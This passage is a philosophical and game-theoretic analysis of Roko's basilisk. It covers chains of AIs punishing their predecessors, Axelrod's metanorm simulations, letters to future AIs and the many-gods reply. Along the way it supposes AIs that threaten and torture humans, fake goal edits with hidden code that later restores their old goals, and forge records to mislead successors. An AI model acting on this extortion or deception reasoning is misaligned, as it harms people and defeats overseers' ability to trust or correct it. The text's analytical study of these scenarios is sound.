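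This would greatly change the earlier calculation. Punishing humans used up a thousand stars, but a millionth of everything within reach is about $2 \times 10^{15}$ stars, or two trillion times as many. The table shows how well people would have to tell a real punisher from a bluffer (the quantity $d$, which can't be higher than 1) before punishing was better than bluffing. As before, it assumes that the AI is certain to have someone to punish.

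| What people's belief would gain the AI | No risk of attack | Expected loss of a billionth | Expected loss of a millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years' head start | about 1 in 3 billion | about 2 in 3 | never worthwhile |
| One in a million more chance of existing | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | never worthwhile |
| One in a hundred more chance of existing | 1 in 20 million billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

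A larger universe no longer makes punishment more attractive, because the AI's potential losses grow in proportion to its potential gains. Even an expected loss of a billionth of the universe matters far more than the stars used for the punishment.

The worried user still thought that punishing might be worthwhile, and that one in a million was probably far too high an estimate of the risk. If hostile AIs greatly outnumbered friendly ones, the hostile ones might join forces to defeat them. Civilizations might also be too far apart to meet. Only about 20 billion galaxies are close enough for a protective AI setting out today to reach Earth. If such AIs arise in far fewer than one in 20 billion galaxies, probably none is within range.

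The punisher could try to hide what it had done, but this might not work against an AI that could take its computers apart. If the punishment was already over, attacking would rescue nobody, so the protective AI would need another reason to carry out its threat.

### Changes for the worse

Changing an AI's goals could also make the punishment harsher. Omohundro described an exception to an AI's tendency to protect its goals from change, credited to Carl Shulman, in which an AI gives itself a desire for retribution. If others can see that it wants to hurt anyone who harms it, even when retaliating would harm the AI too, they have a reason to leave it alone. An exploring AI that expected to meet strangers might do this.

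If the AI defined harm too broadly, its new desire for retribution might extend to people who had delayed its creation. A careful AI would limit that desire to future attacks, since punishing anything earlier couldn't deter anyone. But a hurried or faulty change might produce a less careful AI, which would then protect its new desire as firmly as the old AI had protected its curiosity.

So frequent tampering doesn't necessarily make people safer. Suppose each rewrite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an AI that punishes the same people a thousand times as severely, and otherwise ends the punishment. After one rewrite, the expected amount of punishment is the same as before.

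The harsher AI would strengthen the basilisk's threat, though, only if it spared the people who had helped the basilisk. An AI with new goals would have little reason to spare them. If it hurt everybody, or chose its victims on some other basis, people in 2010 would have had more to fear from the future but no more reason to help the basilisk.

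## A chain in which each AI may be punished by the next

Suppose humans can build an AI, A1, which can build a more capable AI, A2. Each would have preferred its builder to build it sooner. If A2 punishes whoever delayed it, then A1, much like Roko's readers in 2010, has to predict what an AI that doesn't exist yet will do to it for holding back. A3, built by A2, could threaten A2 in the same way, and so on, in a regress of punishers.

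If A1 gives in, it will put everything it can spare into building A2, just as Roko's AI wanted humans to do for it, and will do very little exploring. The same goes for A2 if it gives in to A3. If every AI in the chain gives in, each one mostly builds the next.

A1 would therefore gain less from frightening humans, because it couldn't keep most of what their help brought it. If it had to spend 99% of its resources on A2, a ten-year head start would gain it about a third of a galaxy instead of thirty galaxies. But a third of a galaxy still has about thirty billion stars, and punishing humans would use only a thousand. So A1 could fear A2 and still have a reason to threaten humans. The chain might even make things worse for humans, because by delaying A1 they also delayed A2, which might punish them as well.

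### If A1 can refuse, can humans?

It's hard to imagine a superintelligence giving up its plans because of something it might build later. If A1 can ignore A2, perhaps humans can ignore A1:

1. A1 can reasonably ignore A2's threat.
2. Humans stand to A1 as A1 stands to A2.
3. So humans can reasonably ignore A1's threat.

Whether this argument from parity works depends on why A1 can ignore A2's threat. If A2, once it existed, would gain nothing by punishing A1, then humans can ignore A1's threat for the same reason. But if A1 can ignore the threat because it is a superintelligence and can protect itself, that reason doesn't apply to humans.

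A1 would know far more about A2 than any human knows about A1. It might write A2's code itself, and would then be in the position of Alice, who could read in Bob's code what he would do. People in 2010 could hardly tell a real punisher from a bluffer, but A1 could, so A2 would have much more to gain than A1 from being a real punisher. If A1 can reasonably ignore even a threat it has checked, humans can surely ignore one they can't check. If A1 has to give in because of what it read in A2's code, humans still might not have to, since they have no code to read.

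Humans also discount remote suffering steeply, as Turchin (2017) pointed out in the open letter *Message to any future AI*. Few people work on extending life, even though they know they are going to die. He thought a future AI would know this and wouldn't bother with the basilisk's threat, because it doesn't motivate anyone. A superintelligence might take a remote threat more seriously than humans would, so A2 could have a reason to threaten A1 even if A1 had none to threaten humans.

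These differences help humans, but the difference in power doesn't. If A1 is a singleton, it can avoid punishment by not building A2. One person can't prevent A1 by refusing to build it, because other people may build it anyway.

Turchin (2021) suggested a reply in *Message to Any Future AI*, an expanded version of the letter. If one group decides not to build an AI, another may build one six months later, but it will have different training data and goals, so it won't be the same AI. This may reassure someone who would have led their own project, but it does little to reassure someone who only declined to donate, since the project would still have produced much the same AI slightly later. Humanity as a whole, however, has the same power over A1 that A1 has over A2, and Roko advised using it.

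### Editing oneself to be immune

A1 might also be much better than humans at committing itself to refuse. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argued that an AI may deliberately change what it wants in order to change how others treat it. They imagined a paperclip-making AI that worries about blackmail. It gives itself an enormous dislike of giving in and convinces potential blackmailers that the change is real. They leave it alone, and it makes more paperclips than it would have with its original goal.

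Changing its goal is worthwhile for an AI only if it expects to do better by the standards of its old goal, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of what it wants. A1 could probably meet these conditions. It could edit itself before starting work on A2, and A2 could later inspect the result. A2 would then gain nothing from a policy of punishing A1 for refusing. Even a causal reasoner would have reason to make this edit, because A2 would not yet have chosen its policy.

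Miller and colleagues suggested a similar edit to protect against Pascal's mugging, a threat so enormous that the victim may give in even though it is almost certainly empty. In their example, an agent tells the paperclip maker that it controls an infinite universe and will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the paperclip maker gives it a few resources. A one-in-a-trillion chance that this is true could be enough to make the paperclip maker comply. A threat from an AI that nobody has built yet could work on A1 in the same way, so A1 might want this protection too.

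The edit would be hard to get right because blackmail is hard to define, and an AI that refused anything resembling a threat would be unable to make ordinary purchases. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing, and one has made itself unable to accept less than $80. That looks close to blackmail, but Miller and colleagues asked how it differs from a player who reasonably insists on $50, or a barista who won't hand over a latte without being paid $3.95.

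An AI could also fake the change. It could hide a virus near its code that would later restore its old goal, even if the AI no longer wanted that goal by then. Miller and colleagues expected other agents to suspect this and trust the edit less. A2 would have to make sure that A1's refusal was permanent, but as the more capable AI, it would have a good chance of finding any such virus.

Humans can't rewrite their motives like this. They can resolve to ignore A1, and they have the advantage of moving first, as A1 does with A2. But a person who resolves this may still give in, and A1 would have to work out from very old records who had meant it.

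A1 might not need the edit anyway. Miller and colleagues thought an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably keep its goals unchanged, because it wouldn't have to care how others treated it. If that is why A1 can ignore A2, its example doesn't support humans doing the same. The argument from parity works only if A1 refuses for reasons that also apply to humans, such as A2 having nothing to gain by punishing it afterwards.

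### Punishing an AI for being lenient

A2 might instead punish A1 for failing to punish humans. This would give A1 a motive that the objection from time and motive leaves out. Even if A1 wanted only to explore and had no use for humans, it could still punish them out of fear of A2.

Let $c$ be what an AI loses by punishing somebody and $P$ what it loses if a later AI punishes it. (In the game between a person and the AI, $P$ was the person's loss.) Suppose humans have held back, $c$ is 1 and $P$ is 10. Suppose also that there will be exactly three AIs, and that they all know this. Backward induction starts with the last AI, A3.

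| AI | Payoff if it punishes | Payoff if it is lenient | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | $-1$ | $0$, because no AI comes after it | Spares A2 |
| A2 | $-1$ | $0$, because A3 will spare it | Spares A1 |
| A1 | $-1$ | $0$, because A2 will spare it | Spares humans |

No later AI can punish A3, so it doesn't punish A2 for being lenient. A2 can foresee this and has no reason to punish A1, and A1 then has no reason to punish humans. The reasoning works backward from the last AI, as it did from the last town in the chain store example, so the result is the same for a chain of a thousand AIs. It is also the same for any $P$, because no AI ever incurs it.

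As with the chain store, a little doubt can change the result. Suppose there is a chance $v$ that A3 wants to punish leniency for its own sake. A2 then expects to lose $10v$ if it spares a lenient A1 and 1 if it punishes it, so it punishes when $v$ is above 1/10. A1 can foresee this and punishes humans, because it would rather lose 1 than 10. In a chain of any length, a chance slightly above 1/10 that the last AI is vindictive is enough to make all the others harsh.

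The last AI would have to be peculiarly vindictive, though. It would have to want to punish an AI for not punishing another AI, whose own offense was perhaps not punishing a third. If it were equally likely to hate punishment and punish anyone who inflicted it, the two risks would cancel out and the other AIs would have no reason to incur $c$.

### A chain with no known end

An AI may not know whether it is the last. Let $s$ be the chance that an AI will have a successor able to punish it. The chain is endless only in the sense that another AI is always possible; if $s$ is 0.2, four in five chains stop at the first AI, A1.

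Suppose every AI is expected to follow one rule: punish the humans who held back, and punish any earlier AI that failed to punish when the rule required it. An AI that follows the rule loses $c$. An AI that breaks it saves $c$ but loses $P$ if a successor exists, so it loses $sP$ on average. It does better by following the rule if

$$sP > c.$$

The successor has the same reason to enforce the rule, because it may have a successor too. No AI has to enjoy punishing anyone, and the chain doesn't depend on a final AI to enforce the rule. The results for $c = 1$ and $P = 10$ are as follows.

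| Chance of a successor, $s$ | Average loss from leniency if later AIs enforce the rule | Loss from punishing | Can fear keep the rule going? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

Punishing is self-supporting only when $s > 0.1$. In that case, A1 might torture billions of people even though no AI in the chain wants it to.

But leniency is also an equilibrium at every value of $s$, because if each AI expects its successors to punish nobody, punishing lowers its payoff by 1 and protects it from nothing. When $s$ is 0.2, a chain in which all the AIs punish and a chain in which none do are both equilibria, and the model gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

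The same calculation could support other rules just as well, such as a rule that every AI must paint its probes blue, or that no AI may harm the species that built it. With $s$ at 0.2, an AI that followed this last rule only out of fear would leave humans alone unless it could gain more than 2 by hurting them.

A1 also has to consider that its possible successors might follow different rules. Let $x$ be the share of them that would punish it for leniency and $y$ the share that would punish it for harshness. A1 punishes humans only if

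$$s(x - y)P > c.$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $P = 10$, the share of successors that punishes leniency must exceed the share that punishes harshness by more than 50 percentage points. A split of 60% to 40% would not be enough, because leniency takes no resources.

This advantage for leniency shrinks as $P$ grows, and $P$ could be far larger than ten times $c$. If a successor could take away a millionth of everything A1 can reach, as in the earlier example of a protective AI, $P$ would be two trillion times $c$, and $sP$ would exceed $c$ once $s$ passed 1 in 2 trillion. A1's choice would then depend very little on the exact chance of having a successor and a great deal on what the successor would want. Even a tiny surplus of harsh or kind successors could make A1 act the same way.

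The model may make a harsh chain look too easy to sustain, because in it an AI loses no more by punishing a superintelligence than by punishing humans. A1 could fight back or hide, so suppose A2 loses 5 by punishing it. With $s$ at 0.2 and $P$ at 10, A2's expected loss from letting A1 off is only 2, so it does, and A1 can spare humans. For the chain to hold, $s$ would have to be above 0.5. If A2 is an improved version of A1, it may also see no sense in punishing A1.

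### Organizations that outlive their members

Economists have studied chains like this in organizations whose members come and go. In *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, Cremer (1986) showed that people with finite careers will cooperate more if the organization goes on forever. Members near the end of their careers have little to lose by slacking, and the others can allow for that, but a young member who slacks risks losing the others' cooperation for the rest of their career. Cremer found that giving the youngest workers the hardest jobs can therefore be best.

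Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved more generally that players can sustain almost any outcome that benefits all of them if they live long enough and overlap for long enough.

So a chain of mortal players doesn't have to unravel, even though each has a last move. But Kandori's result is about outcomes that are good for the players. Once humans have held back, a rule of punishing them leaves A1 worse off than a rule of sparing them, and leaves A2 and A3 no better off. The rule could benefit the AIs only if fear of it had made humans hurry, which again depends on whether people could tell that the AIs would follow it.

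A1 and A2 must also exist at the same time. If A1 has finished exploring and shut itself down by the time A2 arrives, A2 cannot punish it.

These chains also depend on good records. Suppose A3 discovers that A2 never punished A1. A2 may have been lenient, or A1 may have punished humans as the rule required and deserved no punishment. To judge A2, A3 has to know what A1 did. A4 has to know what A1 did and how A2 and A3 responded.

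*Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (Bhaskar, 1998) studies this kind of problem in a model where each generation supports the one before. When later generations know too little about the past, the arrangement can survive only if people choose partly at random, and small random differences in what people want are enough to make it fail. *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability* (Yoon, 2001) shows that cooperation is impossible in some games if newcomers can see only recent history. A superintelligence could keep excellent records, but A1 would have a strong motive to forge its own. It could spare humans and leave convincing evidence that it had tortured them.

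People don't seem to play such games very well. In *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (1998), Offerman, Potters and Verbon had volunteers play a simple one and write out full strategies for it. Without advice on how to play, the volunteers failed to use the links between generations to support cooperation. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared groups that replaced one member at a time with groups that replaced both members at once. Newcomers to the overlapping groups responded to what had happened before they arrived, but cooperation hardly rose. A superintelligence would understand the game better than these volunteers did, but it would still have to guess which of several equilibria its successors would follow.

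### Axelrod's simulations

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated a group whose members punish each other for failing to punish. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005), Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt his simulations and ran them for much longer.

Twenty simulated agents get repeated chances to cheat. An agent that cheats gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Each of the others has the same chance of seeing the cheating. The simulation draws that chance at random every time and gives it to the agent beforehand. An agent that sees the cheating can punish the cheater, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the cheater loses 9.

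Each agent has two traits: boldness, the highest risk of being seen that it will accept when it cheats, and vengefulness, the probability that it punishes cheating it sees. After every four rounds, agents with unusually high scores leave two copies and those with unusually low scores leave none. Random mutations occasionally change a trait.

Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations each and got three quite different outcomes, but he concluded that in the long run agents would become bold and stop punishing. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed his conclusion with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. Vengeful agents tend to die out because punishing a cheater hurts the punisher a lot, while cheating hurts everyone only a little.

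Axelrod then let agents punish anyone they saw ignoring a cheat, again lowering the punisher's payoff by 2 and the punished agent's by 9. He called this a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. In all five runs, the agents became vengeful and almost stopped cheating. He concluded that metanorms could prevent cheating if the starting conditions were good enough. This seems to support a chain in which A1 punishes humans because A2 would punish A1 for being lenient.

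When Galan and Izquierdo ran this version 1,000 times, they also found that the norm almost always held after 100 generations. But over hundreds of thousands of generations it usually collapsed. When almost nobody cheats, the few who do choose moments when they are very unlikely to be seen. An agent that notices the cheating and ignores it is equally unlikely to be seen, so it usually escapes punishment and keeps the 2 points it would have lost by punishing the cheater. Vengefulness slowly falls, cheating becomes safer, and eventually everyone cheats and nobody punishes.

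The result also depended on details that Axelrod had chosen more or less arbitrarily. Galan and Izquierdo divided by ten both the penalty for not punishing and the loss to the agent imposing it. They thought this was more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who don't complain about it. The norm then collapsed quickly. It also collapsed sooner when mutations were a tenth as frequent, or when the program picked pairs of agents at random and copied the better scorer of each pair. But raising the reward for cheating from 3 to 10 made the norm hold in almost every run, because more agents cheated and those who ignored cheating were therefore caught more often.

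The simulated agents had far more reason to punish than A1 would. Up to 18 others might see an agent ignore a cheat, and each could take 9 points from it. Punishing the cheat would lose the agent only 2 points. If all 18 are vengeful, the agent loses less on average by punishing as soon as each has more than about a 1.2% chance of noticing. A1 could be punished by at most one immediate successor. With the same point values, A1 would lose less by punishing only if that successor had more than a 22% chance of existing and finding out.

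Axelrod's model also uses a single trait for punishing cheats and for punishing those who ignore them. Galan and Izquierdo doubted that the norm could last without this link, because agents that followed the norm without enforcing it would do better than those that enforced it. An AI could easily be willing to do one kind of punishing but not the other. It might punish humans to protect itself but make no effort to punish a lenient predecessor.

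With metanorms, Galan and Izquierdo found two stable states in their simulations, one in which everybody punishes and one in which nobody does. In this respect, the simulations agree with the model of an endless chain. Which state lasts depends on the size of the penalties and on how traits pass from one generation to the next. We don't know either of these for a chain of future AIs.

### Messages to a future AI

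Several writers have tried to use the fear of a stronger AI to protect humans. In a letter to any future AI, Turchin argues that killing humanity is not in its interest, because something more powerful may be watching. The AI might be inside a simulation that tests how it treats its makers. If it broke out, it might only reach another simulation, and it can't know how many levels there are.

Turchin built on a 2007 proposal by Rolf Nelson. Nelson promised that if humans ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate the hostile AIs they might have built instead and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real hostile AI couldn't be sure it wasn't simulated, so it would have a reason not to destroy humanity.

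Turchin put rough numbers on this. The AI should give at least a 50% chance to being in a simulation, a 10% chance to the simulation's being a test of its behaviour, and a 10% chance to the test's being about whether it harms its makers, which multiply to 0.5%. Looking after humans would take less than a millionth of its resources, a share at least 5,000 times smaller than the risk of being switched off. This is the condition $sP > c$ again, but here the AI's fear of punishment benefits humans. The percentages are guesses, but looking after humans would still be worthwhile for the AI if the combined probability were a thousand times lower.

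One objection is that some other watcher might switch the AI off for sparing humans. Turchin replied that wrongly killing humans would be the worse mistake, because an AI can't easily undo it, whereas an AI that spares them can change its mind later. Turchin therefore advised AIs to put off all irreversible acts at least until they had finished improving themselves or had completely explored the universe, whichever came first. Causing unbearable suffering also counts as irreversible. An AI that followed this advice would put off punishing anyone, but not necessarily forever, since it might finish improving itself even though it could never finish exploring.

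The risk of an irreversible mistake is a better reason for waiting than being too busy exploring. But it would apply just as well to an AI with no successors, because waiting preserves the AI's freedom to decide later.

In the 2021 version, Turchin also argued from the AI's own position in a chain that "your own future will cooperate with you if you cooperate with your past." Suppose a traveller stranded in a desert can pay a driver for a ride to town only after they arrive, when the traveller no longer has a reason to pay. A driver who foresees this won't stop. An AI is like a traveller who has already arrived, because humans have built it and it can repay them only afterwards. If it ever builds another AI, it will be in the driver's position.

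*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023), a letter asking an AI to spare humanity, makes a similar argument. Even a very powerful AI couldn't fully control the agents it sends to distant places, because signals can't travel faster than light. Those agents' goals may drift, and they may become able and willing to harm the AI. Sparing its own creators would be a step towards an equilibrium in which agents don't eliminate their creators.

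Such an equilibrium is possible, but so is one in which every AI destroys its maker. If A1 expects A2 to destroy it whatever happens to humans, it gains nothing by sparing them. Sparing humans has to make A2 more likely to spare A1, and the letter doesn't fully explain how it would. A2 might copy A1's example. Or the two might reason so similarly that A1's decision about its makers is good evidence of what A2 will decide about A1, as with two copies in the prisoner's dilemma. If sparing humans takes a millionth of A1's resources, it would be worth doing even if it raised A1's chance of survival by only slightly more than one in a million. That is a reason for mercy, but it relies on A1 and A2 being alike, and successive AIs needn't be.

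A commenter under *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* worried that the letter might persuade an AI to keep humans alive without giving them lives worth living. The arguments in both letters are mainly about extinction, and an AI could preserve humanity and still punish it. Turchin thought a paperclip-making AI would have little reason to torture people, since it might be keeping them to trade with aliens or with the owners of its simulation, and torture would ruin the trade.

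Another commenter passed on a warning from the Bing chatbot that an AI might take some of the letter's reasons as threats or blackmail. That could be a serious problem, because Miller and colleagues had argued three years earlier that an AI may make itself immune to both blackmail and Pascal's mugging. An A1 with that immunity could ignore A2's demand that it punish humans. It could also ignore the suggestion that aliens, a hidden AI or the owners of a simulation will punish it if it doesn't spare humans.

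An open letter written in reply, also called *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, gave a future AI reasons not to preserve most of humanity. It accepted some of the arguments for keeping a few humans, but not for keeping anywhere near as many as there are now. An AI that had read all these letters would know that a stronger AI might one day judge it, but it couldn't infer from this alone what that AI would punish, or whether to be harsh or merciful itself.

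## Rival AIs with opposite demands

Future AIs might make conflicting demands of humans as well as of each other. Suppose AI A would punish everyone who didn't help create it, as Roko's basilisk would, and AI B would punish everyone who helped A. A person would then face a threat of punishment from one of them whether or not they helped A.

B is as easy to imagine as A. It might want the same galaxies as A, or its builders might have thought that anyone who helps create a torturer deserves to suffer. *Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* lists several more such creatures, including one that tortures the families of everyone who didn't create it, and another that tortures the non-creators themselves and farms sweet potatoes. If Roko's argument worked, fear would lead people to build all of them, which is surely impossible. A participant in the 2026 forum exchange added an AI that punishes people for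 not trying to stop A, and another that rewards them with free ice cream for wasting time on such questions.

### Pascal's wager and the many gods

In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that someone who can't tell whether God exists should try to believe. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness. Any chance of that is worth more than the finite pleasures they give up, because a small fraction of infinity is still infinite. The basilisk argument has the same form, with a terrible punishment in place of heaven and donating in place of believing.

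Pascal considered only the Catholic God in his wager. Denis Diderot replied in 1746 that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". If another god might save only Muslims, the same reasoning would support becoming a Muslim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* treats Diderot's remark as the start of the many-gods objection. Later philosophers added many more gods. In 1966 Cargile pointed out that for every real number there could be a god who likes contemplating that number best.

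Diderot's reply doesn't help unbelievers. Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* considers a case where the only possible gods are one who saves Christians and one who saves Muslims. Christians and Muslims then have some chance of heaven, but unbelievers have none. To defend unbelief, a critic needs to propose a possible god who prefers it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* describes the "Professor's God", who rewards people for remaining sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. AI B is most like the "perverse master" that Martin proposed in 1983. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, this god might punish those who wager for him and reward those who don't.

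The existence of many possible basilisks doesn't by itself remove the reason to help one. Suppose ten rival projects each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing an AI that punishes everyone who didn't help that particular project, and a person can help only one. Someone who helps none of them faces a ten-in-a-million chance of punishment, and someone who helps one faces nine in a million. If the punishment is bad enough, helping one is still worthwhile. Holding back would then be better only if some of the AIs treated their rivals' helpers worse than people who did nothing.

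The AIs might well punish people who help a competitor more harshly than people who help nobody, because an AI that wants to be built first loses more to the competitor's helpers. With ten projects, a person who helped one would have more to fear than a person who helped nobody if each AI punished its competitors' helpers over a ninth (about 11%) more harshly. With only two projects, each AI would have to punish the other's helpers more than twice as harshly.

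### How closely the threats must cancel

Let $p_A$ be the chance that A will exist and punish a person who holds back, and $P_A$ the person's loss from that punishment. Let $p_B$ and $P_B$ be the same for B and a person who helps A, and let $h$ again be the loss from helping. Holding back loses the person $p_A P_A$ on average, and helping loses them $h + p_B P_B$. Helping is better only if

$$p_A P_A - p_B P_B > h.$$

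The left side is the net threat. Duncan derived almost the same condition for gods, after replacing the infinite value of heaven with an enormous finite one because infinite values make probabilities irrelevant. If heaven's value were infinite, a lottery ticket with 999,999 chances in a million of winning it would be worth no more than a ticket with one chance in a million, which is absurd.

Suppose both punishments are a billion times as bad as helping, and the chance of A's punishment is 1.01 in a million. The table shows how the better choice depends on the chance of B's punishment.

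| Chance of B's punishment | Net threat, as a multiple of $h$ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,010 | Help A |
| 1.00 in a million | 10 | Help A |
| 1.01 in a million | 0 | Hold back |
| 1.02 in a million | −10 | Hold back |

It isn't much comfort that the threats roughly cancel, because what remains can still be large. In the second row, B's threat cancels 99% of A's, but the remainder is still ten times the loss from helping. If both punishments were another million times worse, the remainder would be ten million times that loss.

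If B is likelier than A, the case for holding back is even stronger. With equal punishments of size $P$, a person has a reason to help only if A's probability exceeds B's by more than $h/P$. In this example that threshold is one in a billion, and nobody can estimate the chances of imaginary AIs that precisely.

### When ignorance is a good enough reason

Our ignorance about the two AIs may justify treating them as equally likely, depending on what kind of ignorance it is.

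In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) distinguished simple cases from complex ones. Leaving home a minute early might change who meets whom, and so which children exist centuries from now. One of them could be a tyrant, but we have no reason to think leaving early is more likely to produce a tyrant than leaving a minute late. In a simple case like this, the unknown effects cancel out in expectation, so we can ignore them. In a complex case, we have specific reasons to expect an action to have certain indirect effects and other reasons to expect the opposite, but no clear way to weigh them.

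The basilisk looks like a complex case, because there are specific reasons to expect both demands. We might expect A's because an AI with almost any goal would prefer to have existed sooner, and B's because an AI that competes with A loses whatever A's helpers gain for it. If somebody's help moves a one-in-a-million chance of existing from B to A, A gains about $2 \times 10^{15}$ stars on average and B loses as many. Even if a thousand rivals shared that loss equally, each would lose about two billion times the thousand stars that punishing might use up. A's rivals therefore have a motive to discourage its helpers, but this doesn't show that $p_A$ and $p_B$ are equal.

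In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett (2024) called it "suspiciously convenient" to assume that such chances always cancel exactly, as people using the many-gods reply sometimes do. He preferred to give less weight to tiny probabilities. In his example, a donor can either save a thousand lives for certain or fund research with a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of producing $10^{27}$ happy lives. Barrett thought the donor should save the thousand, because the research would almost certainly achieve nothing, even though it would produce a billion happy lives on average.

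One way to ignore tiny probabilities is to ignore outcomes as extreme as torture if their total probability is below some threshold. That wouldn't reassure a person who already sees a 1% chance that some AI will torture everybody whatever they do. Torture is then too likely to ignore, so any small addition to the risk counts in full. Barrett instead favours ignoring tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. That rule lets the person disregard a one-in-a-billion chance that helping A would save them, however likely they think torture is in general. But it wouldn't help someone who thought that helping A would lower their risk by a percentage point, since Barrett considers 1% above any plausible threshold.

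Duncan reached a more modest conclusion about gods. The New Testament gives the Christian God some support that a god who favours sceptics lacks. But if a perfectly good god gave people too little evidence, rewarding doubt would be less strange than rewarding belief. Duncan thought nobody could weigh these considerations precisely enough to say which god is more likely, so the wager supports neither belief nor unbelief. An argument for helping A needs the net threat to be positive. Applied to the basilisk, Duncan's reasoning would leave that unsettled, though it wouldn't prove that the net threat is zero.

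### Is the best-known basilisk the likeliest?

Participants in the 2026 exchange disagreed about whether anyone could know even that much. One argued that we have no idea what future AIs would want from us. By the time an AI threatened anyone, it might have gone through the equivalent of millions of years of history and several revolutions in its understanding of reality. There are also many possible AIs, and making one more likely makes another less likely.

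The worried user agreed that much was uncertain, but denied that the probabilities would all cancel out. The user thought a simple basilisk was more likely than one that tortures people for obeying the simple basilisk. The simple basilisk was also far better known, which could make it a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. Fewer people have heard of B, so B's punishments would influence fewer people.

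Defenders of Pascal have answered the many-gods objection in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jordan suggested dismissing outlandish gods that have "no backing of tradition", while Lycan and Schlesinger argued that a perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than its rivals. *Surreal Decisions* (2021), which analyses the wager using different sizes of infinity, remarks that philosophers regularly attack it with gods nobody believes in. B is a similar invention. But a person who takes A seriously only because the stakes are so high can't ignore B just for being improbable, and has to argue that B is less probable than A.

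Fame is weak evidence for that because, as the first participant replied, what people on a forum have heard of will have very little effect on which AI gets built. The worried user accepted this but thought fame might still affect what the AI chose to do, since a threat can work only on people who know about it. But B's threat is aimed at people who would otherwise help A, and anyone who understands A well enough to help it can work out that a rival might object.

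The well-known versions demand different things. Roko's AI wanted people to spend their money on reducing the risks to human survival. The worried user described an AI that wanted to exist and had no concern for humans, and suggested in an April 2026 post that a frightened safety researcher might consider resigning. Somebody who gave everything to AI safety would have satisfied Roko's AI but might have angered this one.

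### Could the AIs agree on a demand?

The worried user's other reply was that AIs that could bargain with each other might stop competing. Most would want to exist, and most wouldn't care about humans. They could all agree that whichever AI eventually arrived would punish people who hadn't helped to create one.

Such an agreement couldn't increase every member's chance of existing if one of them was going to exist anyway. Their chances would already add up to 1, so raising one member's chance would lower the combined chance of the rest. But whichever one came to exist would benefit from an earlier start, so their common demand would have to be for faster progress in general.

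An AI that cared about humans would probably be more likely to come from slow, careful work, so it would prefer people not to hurry. The first participant thought such AIs might be the largest single group, because AIs that had at least partly been given human values would resemble each other, while failed attempts could produce almost anything. The largest group needn't be a majority, and the worried user expected the other AIs to combine against it. The first participant saw no reason for those others to be natural allies, since they might differ from each other as much as from the friendly AIs.

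The worried user also argued that goals rarely have exact opposites. An AI might want to fill the universe with watery planets, but it's hard to say what an AI with the reverse goal would build. Still, AIs can be rivals without having opposite goals. One that wants watery planets and one that wants paperclips would both need the same matter.

Perhaps the possible AIs are so similar that each would regard the others as versions of itself. An AI would then gain little by using a threat to influence which of them people built, as the first participant pointed out. A threat could still speed up the development of all of them, if enough people foresaw the agreement and believed that the AIs would keep it. People would again have to tell a real threat from a bluff, this time by predicting the behavior of a whole group of AIs.

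### Shared norms against extortion

AIs that can reach agreements might also agree to stop threatening anyone. Carrying out a threat uses the threatener's resources and harms the victim, so agents that could end up on either side could all benefit from a rule against threats. Several people in the exchange thought this was one of the better reasons not to fear the basilisk.

The idea draws on *Acausal normalcy* (2023), where Critch argued that it is a mistake to fixate on a deal with one distant agent, such as the basilisk. A civilization that wanted to cooperate with others it could never contact would do better to work out which norms nearly all of them would accept. It could do this without simulating them, by reasoning about what they would agree to, much as moral philosophers do. Critch's main candidates were norms against crossing boundaries without the consent of whoever is on the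 other side. A boundary might be someone's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. Under the same norms, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth.

Torturing a simulated copy of someone to extort money from them would presumably break such a norm. But Critch strongly suspected that AIs wouldn't automatically discover and obey these norms, just as humans often treat each other badly despite having similar ones. Wei Dai commented that most members of this imagined society might be AIs that other civilizations had created by accident, which would make its norms even harder to predict.

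The norms might also leave humans out. Another commenter asked why aliens would bother to treat us well when we can contribute so little in return. The worried user suggested that AIs could forbid extortion among themselves and still torture humans, just as people kill microbes with soap without thinking they have broken any agreement. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a guide for anxious forum users, compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, only some of whom are friendly.

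An AI might include humans anyway because it feared something stronger, which was the hope behind the letters to a future AI. But it might be confident that nothing stronger existed, or that it was clever enough to count as an equal. We can't tell which view it would take.

A norm that did protect humans would restrain B as well as A, since punishing people for helping A is also extortion. It would reduce both $p_A$ and $p_B$ without necessarily changing which is larger. Making both very small would be enough, because the difference between them can't be larger than $p_A$.

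### Does it help to come first?

If the first AI becomes a singleton, at most one of A and B will ever exist, so it matters which is more likely to arrive first. If B came first, it could punish people for having tried to help A even though A never existed, while an early A could protect its helpers from B by preventing B from arising. *Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* treats a creature built in 2050 and an identical one built in 2060 as different basilisks, so even two AIs with the same design could compete in this way.

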